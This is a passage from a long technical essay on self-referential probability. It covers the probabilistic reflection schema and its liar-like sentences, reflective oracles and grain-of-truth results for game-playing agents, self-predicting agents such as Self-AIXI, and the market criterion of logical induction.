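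P can make this error and still be accurate to any finite precision. P is also certain that Pr(G) is above 0.999, and above 1 − 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. No ordinary number is below 1 and above all of these, so in the possible worlds to which P gives weight, Pr(G) is below 1 by an infinitesimal, a positive amount smaller than 1/n for every ordinary n. Logicians call such worlds non-standard.

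Campbell-Moore (2015) points out a drawback of this in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*. We would normally expect probabilities to satisfy the Gaifman condition: the probability that some whole number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. P violates this condition badly. For example, P gives probability 1 to the claim that Pr(G) is below 1, and hence to the claim that Pr(G) is below 1 − 1/n for some whole number n. Yet for each particular n, P gives probability 0 to the claim that Pr(G) is below 1 − 1/n.

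A weaker form of the right-to-left half does follow from the schema:

P(a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b) > 0 implies a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b

If P assigns positive probability to the claim that Pr(φ) lies in the closed interval [a, b], then P(φ) does lie in that interval. To see why, suppose P(φ) is above b. Since P(φ) is also below 2, by the reflection schema P assigns probability 1 to the claim that Pr(φ) lies strictly between b and 2. P therefore assigns probability 0 to the claim that Pr(φ) is at most b, and so also to the claim that it lies in [a, b]. The same argument works if P(φ) is below a.

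### "My probability for this sentence is below 0.3"

Let H be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(H) < 0.3". If P(H) were above 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to "Pr(H) > 0.3", which implies that H is false, so P(H) would be 0. If P(H) were below 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to "Pr(H) < 0.3", which is equivalent to H, so P(H) would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so P(H) must be exactly 0.3.

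H is equivalent to "Pr(H) < 0.3", and P assigns it probability 0.3. P cannot be certain that Pr(H) is exactly 0.3, because it would then be certain that H is false. Instead, P assigns probability 0.3 to Pr(H) being below 0.3 and 0.7 to its being 0.3 or more. For any interval around 0.3, however narrow, P is certain that Pr(H) lies inside it, but remains uncertain whether Pr(H) is below 0.3. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a commentary on the paper, describes this uncertainty as the mechanism that keeps the system consistent.

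H also shows why the schema uses intervals without their endpoints. In the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, one reader asked whether including the endpoints might give a two-way principle, and was told that attempts had so far failed. They had to fail because 0.3 lies in both the interval from 0.2 to 0.3 and the interval from 0.3 to 0.4. If P had to be certain that Pr(H) lies in both, it would be certain that Pr(H) is exactly 0.3, and therefore that H is false.

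The schema constrains P less for some sentences. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (Maurmann, 2014) considers truth-teller sentences, such as a sentence K equivalent to "Pr(K) > 0.3". The schema rules out every value for P(K) except 0, 0.3 and 1, but does not obviously determine which of these values P(K) takes.

| The sentence is equivalent to | P's probability for it | Is it true of P? |
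|---|---|---|
| "My probability is below 1" | 1 | No |
| "My probability is below 0.3" | 0.3 | No |
| "My probability is above 0.3" | 0, 0.3 or 1 | Only if P gives it 1 |

Another reader used sentences like H to argue that P is always uncertain about something, even with unlimited computation. Take any sentence A with positive probability, and a rational number p between a third and two thirds of P(A). Let B be equivalent to "A is true and Pr(B) < p". By the reasoning used for H, P(B) is exactly p. B therefore splits A into two parts, each with less than two thirds of A's probability. We can keep splitting each part in the same way indefinitely, so no single possible world has positive probability.

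### How the proof works

The proof shows that some function agrees with an accurate description of itself. The sentence H illustrates the idea. Suppose that P(H) = x, and consider a second function that is certain of every true statement placing x between two rational numbers. If x is below 0.3, the second function must give H probability 1. If x is above 0.3, it must give H probability 0. If x is exactly 0.3, the description leaves open which side of 0.3 the value is on, so the second function may give H any probability from 0 to 1. On a graph, the permitted values form a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at x = 0.3 and a horizontal line at height 0. The diagonal, where the two functions agree about H, crosses the drop at 0.3. An exact description would force the value 0 at x = 0.3, which would remove the drop and leave nothing for the diagonal to cross. (A reflective oracle avoids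 contradiction in a similar way, by answering at random at the threshold.)

The full proof does this for all sentences at once. Let C be the set of coherent functions on the extended language (which includes Pr) that assign probability 1 to the axioms. Each function in C is a point in a space with one coordinate, between 0 and 1, for each sentence.

C has the properties the proof requires. It is not empty, because the axioms are consistent and a function can put all its weight on one world where they hold. It is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two functions in C is also in C, because we can average the weights they give to the worlds. It is compact, because any sequence of functions in C has a subsequence that converges on every sentence, and the limit is also in C.

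Coherence can be described by equations instead of worlds. Tautologies get probability 1, contradictions get 0, logically equivalent sentences get the same value, and P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). Limits preserve all of these equations, so the limit is coherent. The commentary also describes how to get back from the equations to the worlds. We go through the sentences in order and, for each one not yet decided, toss a coin weighted by its probability given the choices so far to decide whether to add the sentence or its negation. This produces a complete and consistent list of sentences, which contains φ with probability P(φ).

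The description of a function P is the set of all sentences "a < Pr(φ) < b" for which P(φ) lies between a and b. Let f(P) be the set of functions in C that assign probability 1 to every sentence in P's description. This set is never empty, because we can take a world in which the axioms hold, interpret Pr as P in that world, and give that world probability 1. It is also convex, because if two functions assign probability 1 to a sentence, so does any weighted average of them.

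The last condition is that f has a closed graph. Suppose that P₁, P₂, … converge to P, that P′₁, P′₂, … converge to P′, and that each P′ₙ assigns probability 1 to the description of Pₙ. We need to show that P′ assigns probability 1 to the description of P. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) for every large enough n, because the interval is open. For these n, P′ₙ assigns probability 1 to the statement that Pr(φ) lies between a and b, so the limit P′ does too. This step would fail if the interval included its endpoints, because Pₙ(φ) could approach an endpoint from outside.

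By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, if a rule with a closed graph assigns a non-empty convex set of points to each point of a compact convex set, some point belongs to the set assigned to it. So there is a function P in f(P), which means that P is certain of its own description, as the schema requires. Kakutani stated the theorem for finitely many dimensions, but here there is one dimension for every sentence, so the proof needs the later extension to infinitely many dimensions by Fan or Glicksberg.

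### What the theorem leaves open

The proof does not construct P, because Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point without giving a way to find one. No program could compute P anyway, because its probabilities are coherent and its axioms include arithmetic. A program can still approach some functions of this kind in the limit, according to *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*.

P also cannot be certain that the whole schema holds of itself, at least if it is certain that its probabilities are coherent. P is certain of G, so Pr(G) is below 1 in every world P considers possible. If the schema held in such a world, Pr would give probability 1 to the claim that Pr(G) is below 1. That claim is equivalent to G, so Pr(G) would be 1, a contradiction. In the discussion, Christiano confirms that P gives the general statement probability 0, even though the statement is true and P is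 certain of each sentence in its own description. The 2013 paper left open whether a weaker but still useful principle could be both true of P and certain for P. Later work found one that uses expected values in place of probabilities.

The third limit is that the theorem, as originally stated, starts with a theory in a language without Pr and then adds the symbol. Many theories include axiom schemas, which supply one axiom for each formula of the language. In standard set theory, for example, one schema lets us collect the members of a set that satisfy any given formula. In the original statement these formulas could not mention Pr, so the theory could not form the set of sentences to which P gives more than one half. A commenter proposed a repair, which Christiano's side accepted. It allows the axioms to mention Pr as long as they are consistent with the description of every coherent function,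 because the proof needs this to ensure that f(P) is never empty. Standard set theory meets this condition, but an axiom that specifically constrains P's values generally does not.

### Early objections

Some readers thought the schema was trivial. One pointed out that the theorem, as first printed, covered only sentences of the original language, where a function taking only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy the schema. The authors replied that a prime mark was missing from the statement and that the proof covered the extended language. In that language, such a function fails on a sentence equivalent to "my probability is below 0.5". Another reader asked whether P could satisfy the schema by being certain of every statement of the form "a < Pr(φ) < b", true or false. Coherence prevents this, because Pr(φ) cannot lie in two intervals that do not overlap.

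A more serious complaint was that the schema works in only one direction. Some theories of truth keep the rule that if A holds then "A is true" holds, but drop the reverse. Such theories can treat both a sentence and its negation as true, and a one-way rule for probabilities might be just as uninformative. Christiano replied with the converse derived above, in which the only loss is at the endpoints. He compared this to programming, where he never relies on two decimal numbers being exactly equal. The objector accepted this, but noted that P still assigns probability 1 to slightly more claims with "<" than are true. A further reply added that P also assigns probability 1 to slightly too few claims with "≤", and that the two imbalances can be consistent with each other.

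That answers the charge that the schema is empty, but I would not call the remaining error small in every respect.

The paper concludes that tolerating an infinitesimal error overcomes the liar paradox. P's estimate of Pr(G) is off by only an infinitesimal, but P is completely certain of G, and G is false.

One commenter found a weakness in the schema that matters for decisions. Suppose an agent can take a sure 5 or a gamble that pays 10 unless J is true, where J is equivalent to "Pr(J) < 0.1". Since P(J) is 0.1, the gamble seems to be worth 9 on average. But an agent that is certain it will take the sure 5 can satisfy the schema and still be certain that J's probability, conditional on gambling, is above one half. It then values the gamble at less than 5 and takes the sure 5, as it expected. The schema allows this because it constrains only unconditional probabilities, and the agent assigns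 probability 0 to gambling.

### Löb's theorem with probabilities

Leon Henkin asked whether sentences that state their own provability are provable. Löb's theorem implies that arithmetic proves all such sentences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains. Maurmann hoped that a probabilistic version of the theorem would settle the truth-teller sentences in the same way.

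The most direct probabilistic version of Löb's theorem is false. It would state that if P is certain of "if Pr(φ) > 0.9, then φ", then P is certain of φ. Let φ be a contradiction. P gives φ probability 0, so by the reflection schema P is certain that Pr(φ) is below 0.1. P is therefore certain of the conditional, because it is certain that the "if" part is false, but it is not certain of φ. By contrast, a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot prove that it never proves a contradiction.

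Maurmann traces where the usual proof breaks down. Let S be "Santa Claus exists", and let L be equivalent to "if Pr(L) > 0, then Pr(S) = 1". Suppose P(L) is positive. By the schema, P is certain that Pr(L) is positive. In the worlds where L is also true, Pr(S) = 1. These worlds have positive weight, so by the converse of the schema, P(S) is 1. So if P(L) is positive, then P(S) is 1, which is what L states about P.

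The next step in Löb's original proof is to conclude that the theory proves L, and from there that Santa Claus exists. We can't take that step here because L amounts to "Pr(L) is exactly 0 or Pr(S) is exactly 1", and P need not be certain of true claims about exact values. If P(S) is below 1, then P(L) is 0, although L is true of P.

The proof's failure is encouraging for anyone who wants a reasoner to trust its own conclusions, but it does not provide a program that can do so. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* states that the original problem about successor programs would remain open until someone developed a computable version of the theory and showed in detail how a self-modifying program could use it.

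### Other theories of self-referential probability

Banning sentences that refer to their own probabilities would avoid all these difficulties, but Campbell-Moore argues that the ban would exclude too much. It is hard to express "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief" without a language that also allows self-reference. Ordinary remarks can also refer to themselves by accident. A candidate might declare that he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister says today, without knowing that he will be the next prime minister.

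Her own theory extends Saul Kripke's theory of truth, and gives some sentences a range of probabilities instead of a single value. It starts from a set of possible worlds, with weights for how likely each world is from the point of view of the others. It first evaluates sentences that do not mention truth or probability, then sentences about those, and so on until nothing changes. Suppose three worlds have equal weight, and at some stage ψ is true in one, false in another and not yet evaluated in the third. Its probability then lies between 1/3 and 2/3. The claim that it is at least 0.3 is already true and the claim that it is at least 0.7 is already false, but the claim that it is at least 0.5 is not yet evaluated.

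In Campbell-Moore's theory, if we start with no sentences evaluated, H never receives a truth value in any world, so its probability ranges from 0 to 1. The theory of Christiano and his co-authors gives H the single value 0.3. Campbell-Moore's theory is less precise about H, but it can satisfy a suitable version of the Gaifman condition. It also allows exact introspection if we state the principle with a truth predicate. The principle then says that if it is true that φ has probability at least r, the reasoner is certain that φ has probability at least r. However, the theory breaks some ordinary laws of probability. For example, it does not give probability 1 to "λ or not λ", where λ is the liar sentence.

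Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb's *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (2018) starts from a different account of truth, which repeatedly revises the set of true sentences. The liar sentence switches between true and false from one stage to the next. A sentence's probability reflects how often it holds as the revisions continue, including through infinitely many stages. With suitable constraints, the probability of φ equals the probability that φ is true. These are probabilities of sentences about truth, not a reasoner's opinions about its own opinions. Campbell-Moore's thesis *Self-Referential Probability* (2016) develops a revision theory for probability itself. This theory keeps classical logic and the usual laws of probability, but it produces an endless sequence of interpretations, and it is hard to single out any of them as correct.

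The philosopher Michael Caie argues, more radically, that sentences like H undermine the usual arguments for coherence. Suppose that H is about your own probabilities, and that you want to minimise your total squared error on H and its negation. If you give H probability 0.3, H is false. The coherent choice of 0.3 and 0.7 has an error of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and no other coherent choice does better. Giving 0.3 to H and 1 to its negation has an error of 0.09, but is incoherent, because the two probabilities add up to 1.3. Campbell-Moore shows that this way of judging probabilities can even require negative ones, and rejects it. She proposes that a reasoner should use its current probabilities to assess the possible ones, and suggests that it should not use its probabilities for betting in such cases. Her response seems better, since Caie's standard rewards a reasoner for choosing which sentences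 to make true.

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, ask instead which general principles can serve as axioms. Their basic system contains the usual probability laws for finitely many sentences and a rule for inferring Pr(φ) = 1 from a proof of φ. They reject the principle that whatever has probability 1 is true, and this fits the case of G. Very little introspection can be added to the system consistently. Adding "if Pr(φ) = 1, then Pr(Pr(φ) = 1) = 1" as an axiom makes it inconsistent. So does adding the general statement that every provable sentence has probability 1, even though the system proves this for each provable sentence separately.

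Cieśliński and colleagues also consider a stronger system that includes the Gaifman condition. This system is consistent, but it proves that some whole number has a certain property and also proves, of each particular number, that it lacks that property. They regard this as almost as bad as a contradiction and recommend the weaker system. P's failure to satisfy the Gaifman condition therefore counts less against the 2013 theorem than it first appears to, because a classical theory that keeps the condition can also have serious problems.

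### Deferring to oneself

Their most surprising result concerns van Fraassen's Reflection principle. If the expert is the reasoner's present self, the principle becomes:

Pr(φ | Pr(φ) = r) = r

This case is inconsistent with the basic system, although van Fraassen called it uncontroversial. Take G again, and suppose that "Pr(G) = 1" has positive probability. Conditional on "Pr(G) = 1", Reflection gives G probability 1. But G is false whenever Pr(G) = 1, so its conditional probability must also be 0. "Pr(G) = 1" must therefore have probability 0. Since "Pr(G) = 1" is equivalent to the negation of G, Pr(G) is 1. This proves that Pr(G) = 1, so by the rule about proofs "Pr(G) = 1" has probability 1, which contradicts the earlier result that it has probability 0. The inconsistency also causes trouble for the original principle, because a person may be certain that her probabilities will not change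 before tomorrow.

Total Trust, the threshold condition of Dorst and colleagues, fails in a similar way. P gives probability 0.7 to Pr(H) being at least 0.3. On that supposition H is false, so its probability is 0, but Total Trust requires it to be at least 0.3. P does not totally trust itself, although it is right about its own values to any finite precision. The failure depends on the sharp threshold. P is certain that Pr(H) is within any ordinary distance of 0.3, so a condition that takes effect gradually as Pr(H) increases could not distinguish between values on either side of 0.3.

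### Estimating P from outside

A bounded reasoner can sometimes know more about P than P does, even though P has unlimited computation. It can follow the short proof that P(G) = 1, which means P is certain of G, and conclude that G is false. The bounded reasoner can use the schema as a premise about P, whereas P is not certain that the schema holds for its own probabilities. The bounded reasoner can also work out that P(H) is exactly 0.3, and so that H is false.

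The central equation, on which the reasoner's probability for a claim equals its expectation of the idealised reasoner's, gives bad advice here. It would make the bounded reasoner certain of G and give H probability 0.3, when it has proofs that both are false. A rule for deferring to P therefore needs an exception for sentences that turn on P's exact values. (Sentences about the bounded reasoner's own output raise a separate problem.)

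For most other sentences, the schema is almost no help to the bounded reasoner. Functions that satisfy it can differ on claims that the axioms leave open, so it does not pick out a single function to estimate. A reasoner can also describe its own probabilities accurately and still have inaccurate opinions about other things. The axioms of arithmetic already fix P's probability for φ₄ at 0 or 1, and the schema adds only that P is certain that this probability is close to whichever value it is. A bounded reasoner that doesn't know which value is correct still has no better estimate than 0.1.

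## Can a program approximate such a self-describing reasoner?

The 2013 theorem shows that a probability function can describe itself, but the proof gives no way to find such a function. Reflective oracles apply the same idea to programs instead of sentences, and a program is easier to approximate because we can run it for a while and see what it does. In this section, the idealised reasoner is a program that can toss coins and query a reflective oracle.

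We can ask the oracle whether a program that is sure to halt with a 0 or a 1 outputs 1 with probability above p. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no, but when the probability is exactly p it may answer at random, with any odds. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how to find the program's output probability by repeated halving. We ask about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Twenty questions narrow the probability down to an interval about a millionth wide. If a threshold happens to equal the probability, either answer keeps the probability within the interval, because it is an endpoint of both halves.

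### A program that does the opposite

Let M be a program that queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the result. Kleene's recursion theorem lets M refer to its own code in this way. If the oracle returns 1 with probability x, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would always return 1, so x would be 1 and M would never output 1. If 1 − x were below 1/2, the oracle would always return 0, so x would be 0 and M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so x is 1/2 and M outputs 1 half the time.

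With a threshold of 0.3, the same argument shows that M outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7. Under the probabilistic reflection schema, P likewise assigns probability 0.3 to the sentence H, "my probability is below 0.3", and 0.7 to the negation of H. P is uncertain whether its own probability for H is below 0.3, while the oracle randomises its answer when the probability it is asked about equals the threshold.

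The two differ when the threshold is 1. M then outputs 1 with certainty and the oracle always answers 0, just as P gives probability 1 to G, the sentence "my probability is below 1". P is therefore certain of something false, but the oracle's answer is correct because *Reflective Oracles* interprets 0 as "at most p" and 1 as "at least p". Under this interpretation, the oracle never gives a false answer about a program that is sure to halt with a 0 or a 1, but no program can use it to test whether a probability is exactly p.

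### Finitely many questions

Self-reference alone does not make the oracle's answers uncomputable. *Reflective Oracles* considers a finite set of n questions about programs that each call the oracle at most B times, and only on questions in the set. It turns these questions into a game with n(2B + 1) players, each choosing 0 or 1. In a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy, the probabilities with which players choose their moves give the probabilities of the oracle's answers.

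Each question has a main player. The expected payoff of move 1 is the probability that the program outputs 1, and the payoff of move 0 is always p. The main player therefore chooses 1 if the program's probability is above p and 0 if it is below, and may randomise only if the two are equal. The other players copy the main players' probabilities, so that a program can call the oracle several times and get independent answers. Any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria will then find the oracle's answers. The game for the program that does the opposite of what the oracle says needs only three players.

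This method fails for the full oracle, which has to answer infinitely many questions. For any sentence φ, a program can search through all proofs from the axioms of arithmetic, printing 1 if it finds a proof of φ and 0 if it finds a refutation. If φ is provable or refutable, the program halts, and we can learn which by asking the oracle whether the program prints 1 with probability above 1/2. A computable reflective oracle would therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

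A machine with the oracle can use the same search to produce coherent probabilities. It goes through the sentences in order, queries the oracle about each one given those already accepted, and adds the sentence or its negation according to the answer. The list stays consistent because the oracle can give either answer only when the sentence and its negation are each consistent with the list. However, this procedure does not guarantee that the resulting probabilities satisfy the reflection schema.

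### Convergence without a deadline

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can make successive guesses that converge to their answers, but it gives no signal when the guesses have become accurate. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* compares such a program to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any time for a preliminary answer.

The 2016 paper was the first to prove that such an oracle exists, and its proof describes a search. At stage k, the search has a table of answers to the first k questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks that their output so far doesn't conflict with the table. It then extends the table to the next question with finer rounding. If no extension passes the check, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. A reflective oracle exists by the fixed-point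 theorem, so some sequence of tables can be extended forever, and the search eventually settles on one.

We can bound the number of revisions in advance. A table for ten questions gives each question one of 1,025 possible values, so there are about 10³⁰ tables, and the search never needs to return to one it has ruled out. But we cannot bound the time until the last revision, because ruling out a table may require waiting for a program to halt.

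No program can attach guaranteed error bounds to its guesses and have those bounds shrink to zero. If one could, we could compute the oracle to any precision by waiting until the bound was small enough and taking the current guess. But we have just seen that the oracle is not computable.

### Reasoners that can predict each other

The paper uses the oracle to address a problem in game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others will actually do. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in the class they face, because a reasoner that averages over a class of predictors is usually more powerful than any predictor in the class. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma,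 one class that does contain these best responses is the set of strategies that cooperate until a set time or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the class no longer contains all the best responses.

The strategies available to programs with a shared reflective oracle form a class without this defect, because a player can choose its best action using only that oracle. Suppose a player values two actions at 0.8 and 0.6. It can construct a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.8 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.6, ask the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and take the first action if the answer is 1. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but both actions are then equally good.

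*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* repairs and extends this work. It finds that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game, and gives one. Its main theorem covers players who do not know the game or even that they have opponents. It shows that there are limit-computable strategies for which, in every computable game and for every margin ε, the probability that a given player is within ε of its best response tends to 1. These strategies use Thompson sampling, in which the player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if the hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This leads the player to explore, which an ordinary Bayesian player might never do because exploring could cause irreversible harm. The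 theorem does not establish how soon the players will play well.

Two earlier impossibility results seem to rule this out. John Nachbar proved that, in a wide range of repeated games, no class of strategies meets all of four conditions. The players must learn to predict each other, and each must have a nearly best response in the class. Simple changes to a strategy, such as renaming the actions, must produce another strategy in the class. Finally, for every randomising strategy, the class must contain a deterministic one whose every move the randomising strategy makes with at least some fixed probability. The reflective class fails this last condition because it contains a strategy that, in round t, does the opposite of what the t-th program on a list would do. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so this strategy differs from each of them in at least one round.

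Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that learning fails if we add a small random amount to each payoff. Two actions are then almost never exactly equal in value, so rational players stop randomising and become exploitable. According to the 2025 paper, arbitrary real payoffs fall outside the class it covers, and the oracle can fine-tune what it assigns to non-halting programs so that two actions are exactly equal in value. This answers the objection, but makes the result depend on exact ties, which no finite-precision calculation can confirm.

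The assumption that everyone shares one oracle is harder to defend. Two reflective oracles can disagree about programs that never halt, and any probability distribution over sequences is computable with a suitable oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* describes the assumption as hard to justify for separate players. The assumption is more reasonable for a single reasoner that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings.

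### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, plans its future actions by considering every computable environment, giving more weight to simpler ones. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant, Self-AIXI, that chooses only its next action and predicts what it will do afterwards. Their argument required the agent's actual behaviour to be among the possibilities it considers, but they gave no class of behaviours for which this holds. The 2025 paper shows that it holds for the reflective class.

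*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) takes this further with an agent that treats its own actions as part of the world it predicts. The agent uses a reflective version of Solomonoff induction, which predicts by averaging over all programs, with more weight on shorter ones. Ordinary Solomonoff induction is not computable, so it is not one of the programs it averages over, whereas the reflective version belongs to the class it averages over.

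This makes a difference even in simple cases. Suppose that every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the other bits follow no computable rule. The ordinary predictor can fail to learn the repetition, but *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* proves that the reflective one always learns it. If the length of the rule's description plus a fixed constant comes to 100 bits, the forecasts for the repeated bits will be off by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times in the infinite sequence. This bound applies to the predictor's mistakes while it learns from observations, not to the error of a program that is still computing the predictor's forecasts.

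Wyeth's agent can also learn that it sometimes malfunctions. A robot cleaning up a nuclear site may enter a room where radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can notice that its plans fail in that room.

But such an agent may distrust itself unnecessarily. Wyeth imagines one that wants to cross to another island and swims very well, but is not sure it would swim rather than sink once in the water. The self-trust assumption is meant to remove this doubt by requiring the agent to give probability at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis that combines the true environment with its own actual decision rule. Wyeth stated a theorem that, in a deterministic environment, a small enough δ makes the agent's behaviour nearly optimal.

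In a later edit, Wyeth calls the theorem "currently broken" and doubts that it is true as stated. The proof did not account for the agent undervaluing actions it never takes. In the island example, suppose that staying is worth 0.5, swimming across 1 and drowning 0, and that the agent is 99% sure that it follows its own rule and that the rule keeps it on the island. When the agent considers jumping in, it rules out that hypothesis, which gives jumping probability 0. Its expectations then come entirely from the remaining 1%. If that 1% consists mostly of cases in which it drowns, the agent stays, as predicted, and gets 0.5 instead of 1. Reducing the 1% does not help. The reflection schema allowed the same failure in the agent that turned down a good gamble because it was certain that it would. To decide well, an agent therefore needs sensible expectations about what it would do after a choice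 it is sure not to make, as well as accurate self-prediction.

### Oracles with a time limit

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* explains why we can't avoid the problem of unlimited running time just by requiring the oracle to be right only about fast programs, if "fast" means that the running time is polynomial in the input number n. Suppose that the oracle is right about every such program, and let T be a program that runs some long calculation for n steps. If the calculation finishes, T prints the result. Otherwise T asks the oracle what T would print on the input 2ⁿ, and repeats the answer. T is fast for every n because 2ⁿ takes only n + 1 binary digits to write, but each call allows exponentially more steps than the one before. If we start with 10 steps, the next calls allow 1,024 steps and then 2¹⁰²⁴, and the fifth call allows enough to compute the Ack(4,4)-th digit of π. The oracle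 would therefore settle φ₄ for a user who could run only a few steps.

The post solves this by limiting the running time and question length of every later call in the chain, with a limit that depends on the first program's input. If a program exceeds the limit, the oracle may answer anything. The limit can stay the same along the chain but must not grow. If it had to shrink at every call, every chain would end, and no program could query the oracle about itself running under the same time limit.

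With a fixed limit there are only finitely many questions, so the oracle is computable in the same way as in the finite game. It is still far from practical, because there are about 10³⁰ questions of 100 binary digits and their answers may all depend on one another. The post argues that such an oracle would be very powerful. For example, one could find out whether a puzzle has a solution by asking the oracle whether a program that guesses at random solves it with probability above some threshold, set lower than the chance of a single lucky guess. The post describes about two hours' work, and a commenter noted that its existence proof was not yet rigorous.

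Limiting the oracle removes any guarantee about longer calculations, which are the ones a bounded reasoner most needs to estimate. Limited oracles may be more useful as components. *Bounded oracle induction* uses a limited oracle to rebuild logical induction, and other work constructs polynomial-time predictors that refer to one another.

### Answering before the search settles

Reflective oracles show that reasoners can predict themselves and each other without contradiction, but they are much less useful for understanding a reasoner with limited computing time. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with bounded rationality, because agents with that much computing power never need to ration it.

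In the running example, there is one program for each digit d, which computes the Ack(4,4)-th digit of π and prints 1 if it is d and 0 otherwise. The 2016 search will eventually answer correctly about all ten programs, but until the programs halt, its check allows any answers, and it may well answer 0 for every digit. The 2025 version allows programs with ten possible outputs, whose probabilities must add up to 1, but it could still put all the probability on a single digit. These preliminary answers depend on the order in which the search tries the possibilities, and nothing in either construction favours a probability of 0.1 for each digit.

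## How can an estimate be calibrated before the answer is known?

A bounded reasoner needs a rule for giving each possible digit a probability of 0.1 before the calculation ends. We can test such a rule only on many claims together, because any single claim is either true or false. A reasoner's estimates are calibrated when about a fraction p of the claims it gives a probability near p turn out to be true. In this section, the idealised reasoner is a process that works through every proof from the axioms. It gives a claim probability 1 once it has proved the claim and 0 once it has refuted it, and the bounded reasoner tries to estimate that verdict in advance.

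### Earlier proposals

*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) starts from the problem of betting on a remote digit of π. Someone who fully followed the standard theory would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking's relaxed rule removes this demand, but it allows a person to give the digit 7 a probability of 0.6 just as it allows 0.1, as long as her probabilities for all ten digits add up to 1.

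Haim Gaifman returned to the problem in 2004. He assigned probabilities to a limited set of sentences and required them to be consistent only with the logical connections that a limited amount of deduction would reveal. This makes it reasonable to be unsure of a true statement of arithmetic. But many different sets of probabilities meet this requirement, so a claim about a distant digit of π can still have almost any probability.

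Paul Christiano proposed an algorithm in 2014 that assigns probabilities to sentences and updates them on observations. According to MIRI's *New report*, the main difficulty was relaxing logical consistency without losing the ability to draw useful conclusions. Christiano treated mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, so that observing the world could give evidence about abstract mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues group his method with Hacking's because it too does not specify what the probabilities should be before a proof is found.

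*Inductive Coherence* addresses the period before the answer is known. Suppose a program writes three claims for each day n in at most n^k steps, for some fixed k, and exactly one of the three is provably true. The sum of the probabilities the reasoner gives those claims on day n must then approach 1 as n grows, even if the proofs become so long that the reasoner falls further and further behind in finding them. If two of the three claims are always contradictions, the third is always a theorem and its probability must approach 1.

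An algorithm in the same paper meets this requirement. It draws programs at random, reads their outputs as lists of claims, and accepts each list unless it finds a conflict with what it has already accepted. A sentence's probability is the chance that the algorithm eventually accepts it.

The requirement extends from three alternatives to any fixed number, so the ten probabilities for the Ack(n,n)-th digit of π must add up to nearly 1. This still allows one digit to get 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reported that its researchers could make a reasoner either respect logical patterns or learn frequencies such as one in ten, but "found that it is difficult to get both at once".

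### A market in sentences

Logical induction achieves both with a single requirement, which Garrabrant and colleagues describe in terms of a market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and must buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants at that price. A price of ten cents for φₙ, the claim that the Ack(n,n)-th digit of π is a 7, means the reasoner gives it a probability of 0.1.

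A slow deductive process adds to a list of theorems every day. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner can see this list, but for most claims about long calculations, neither the claim nor its negation will appear on it until much later.

Each trader is a program that has a number of steps polynomial in n (at most n², say, or n¹⁰) to write down its trading strategy for day n. The strategy is a formula that turns the prices up to and including that day's into orders to buy or sell. The formula must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price can change the order only slightly.

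To work out whether a trader is ahead, we must value its shares in claims that are still open. A plausible world on day n assigns true or false to every sentence, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes every theorem on that day's list true. It may still contradict the axioms in a way that the deductive process has not yet revealed. The same holdings might be worth five dollars more than they cost in one plausible world and three dollars less in another.

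A trader exploits the market if, over time and across all plausible worlds, its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion is a logical inductor.

For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the deductive process lists the theorem on day 20, the trader never loses more than 10 dollars. From then on, every share is worth a dollar in all plausible worlds. By day 120 the trader has paid 60 dollars for shares worth 120, and its profit grows by 50 cents a day.

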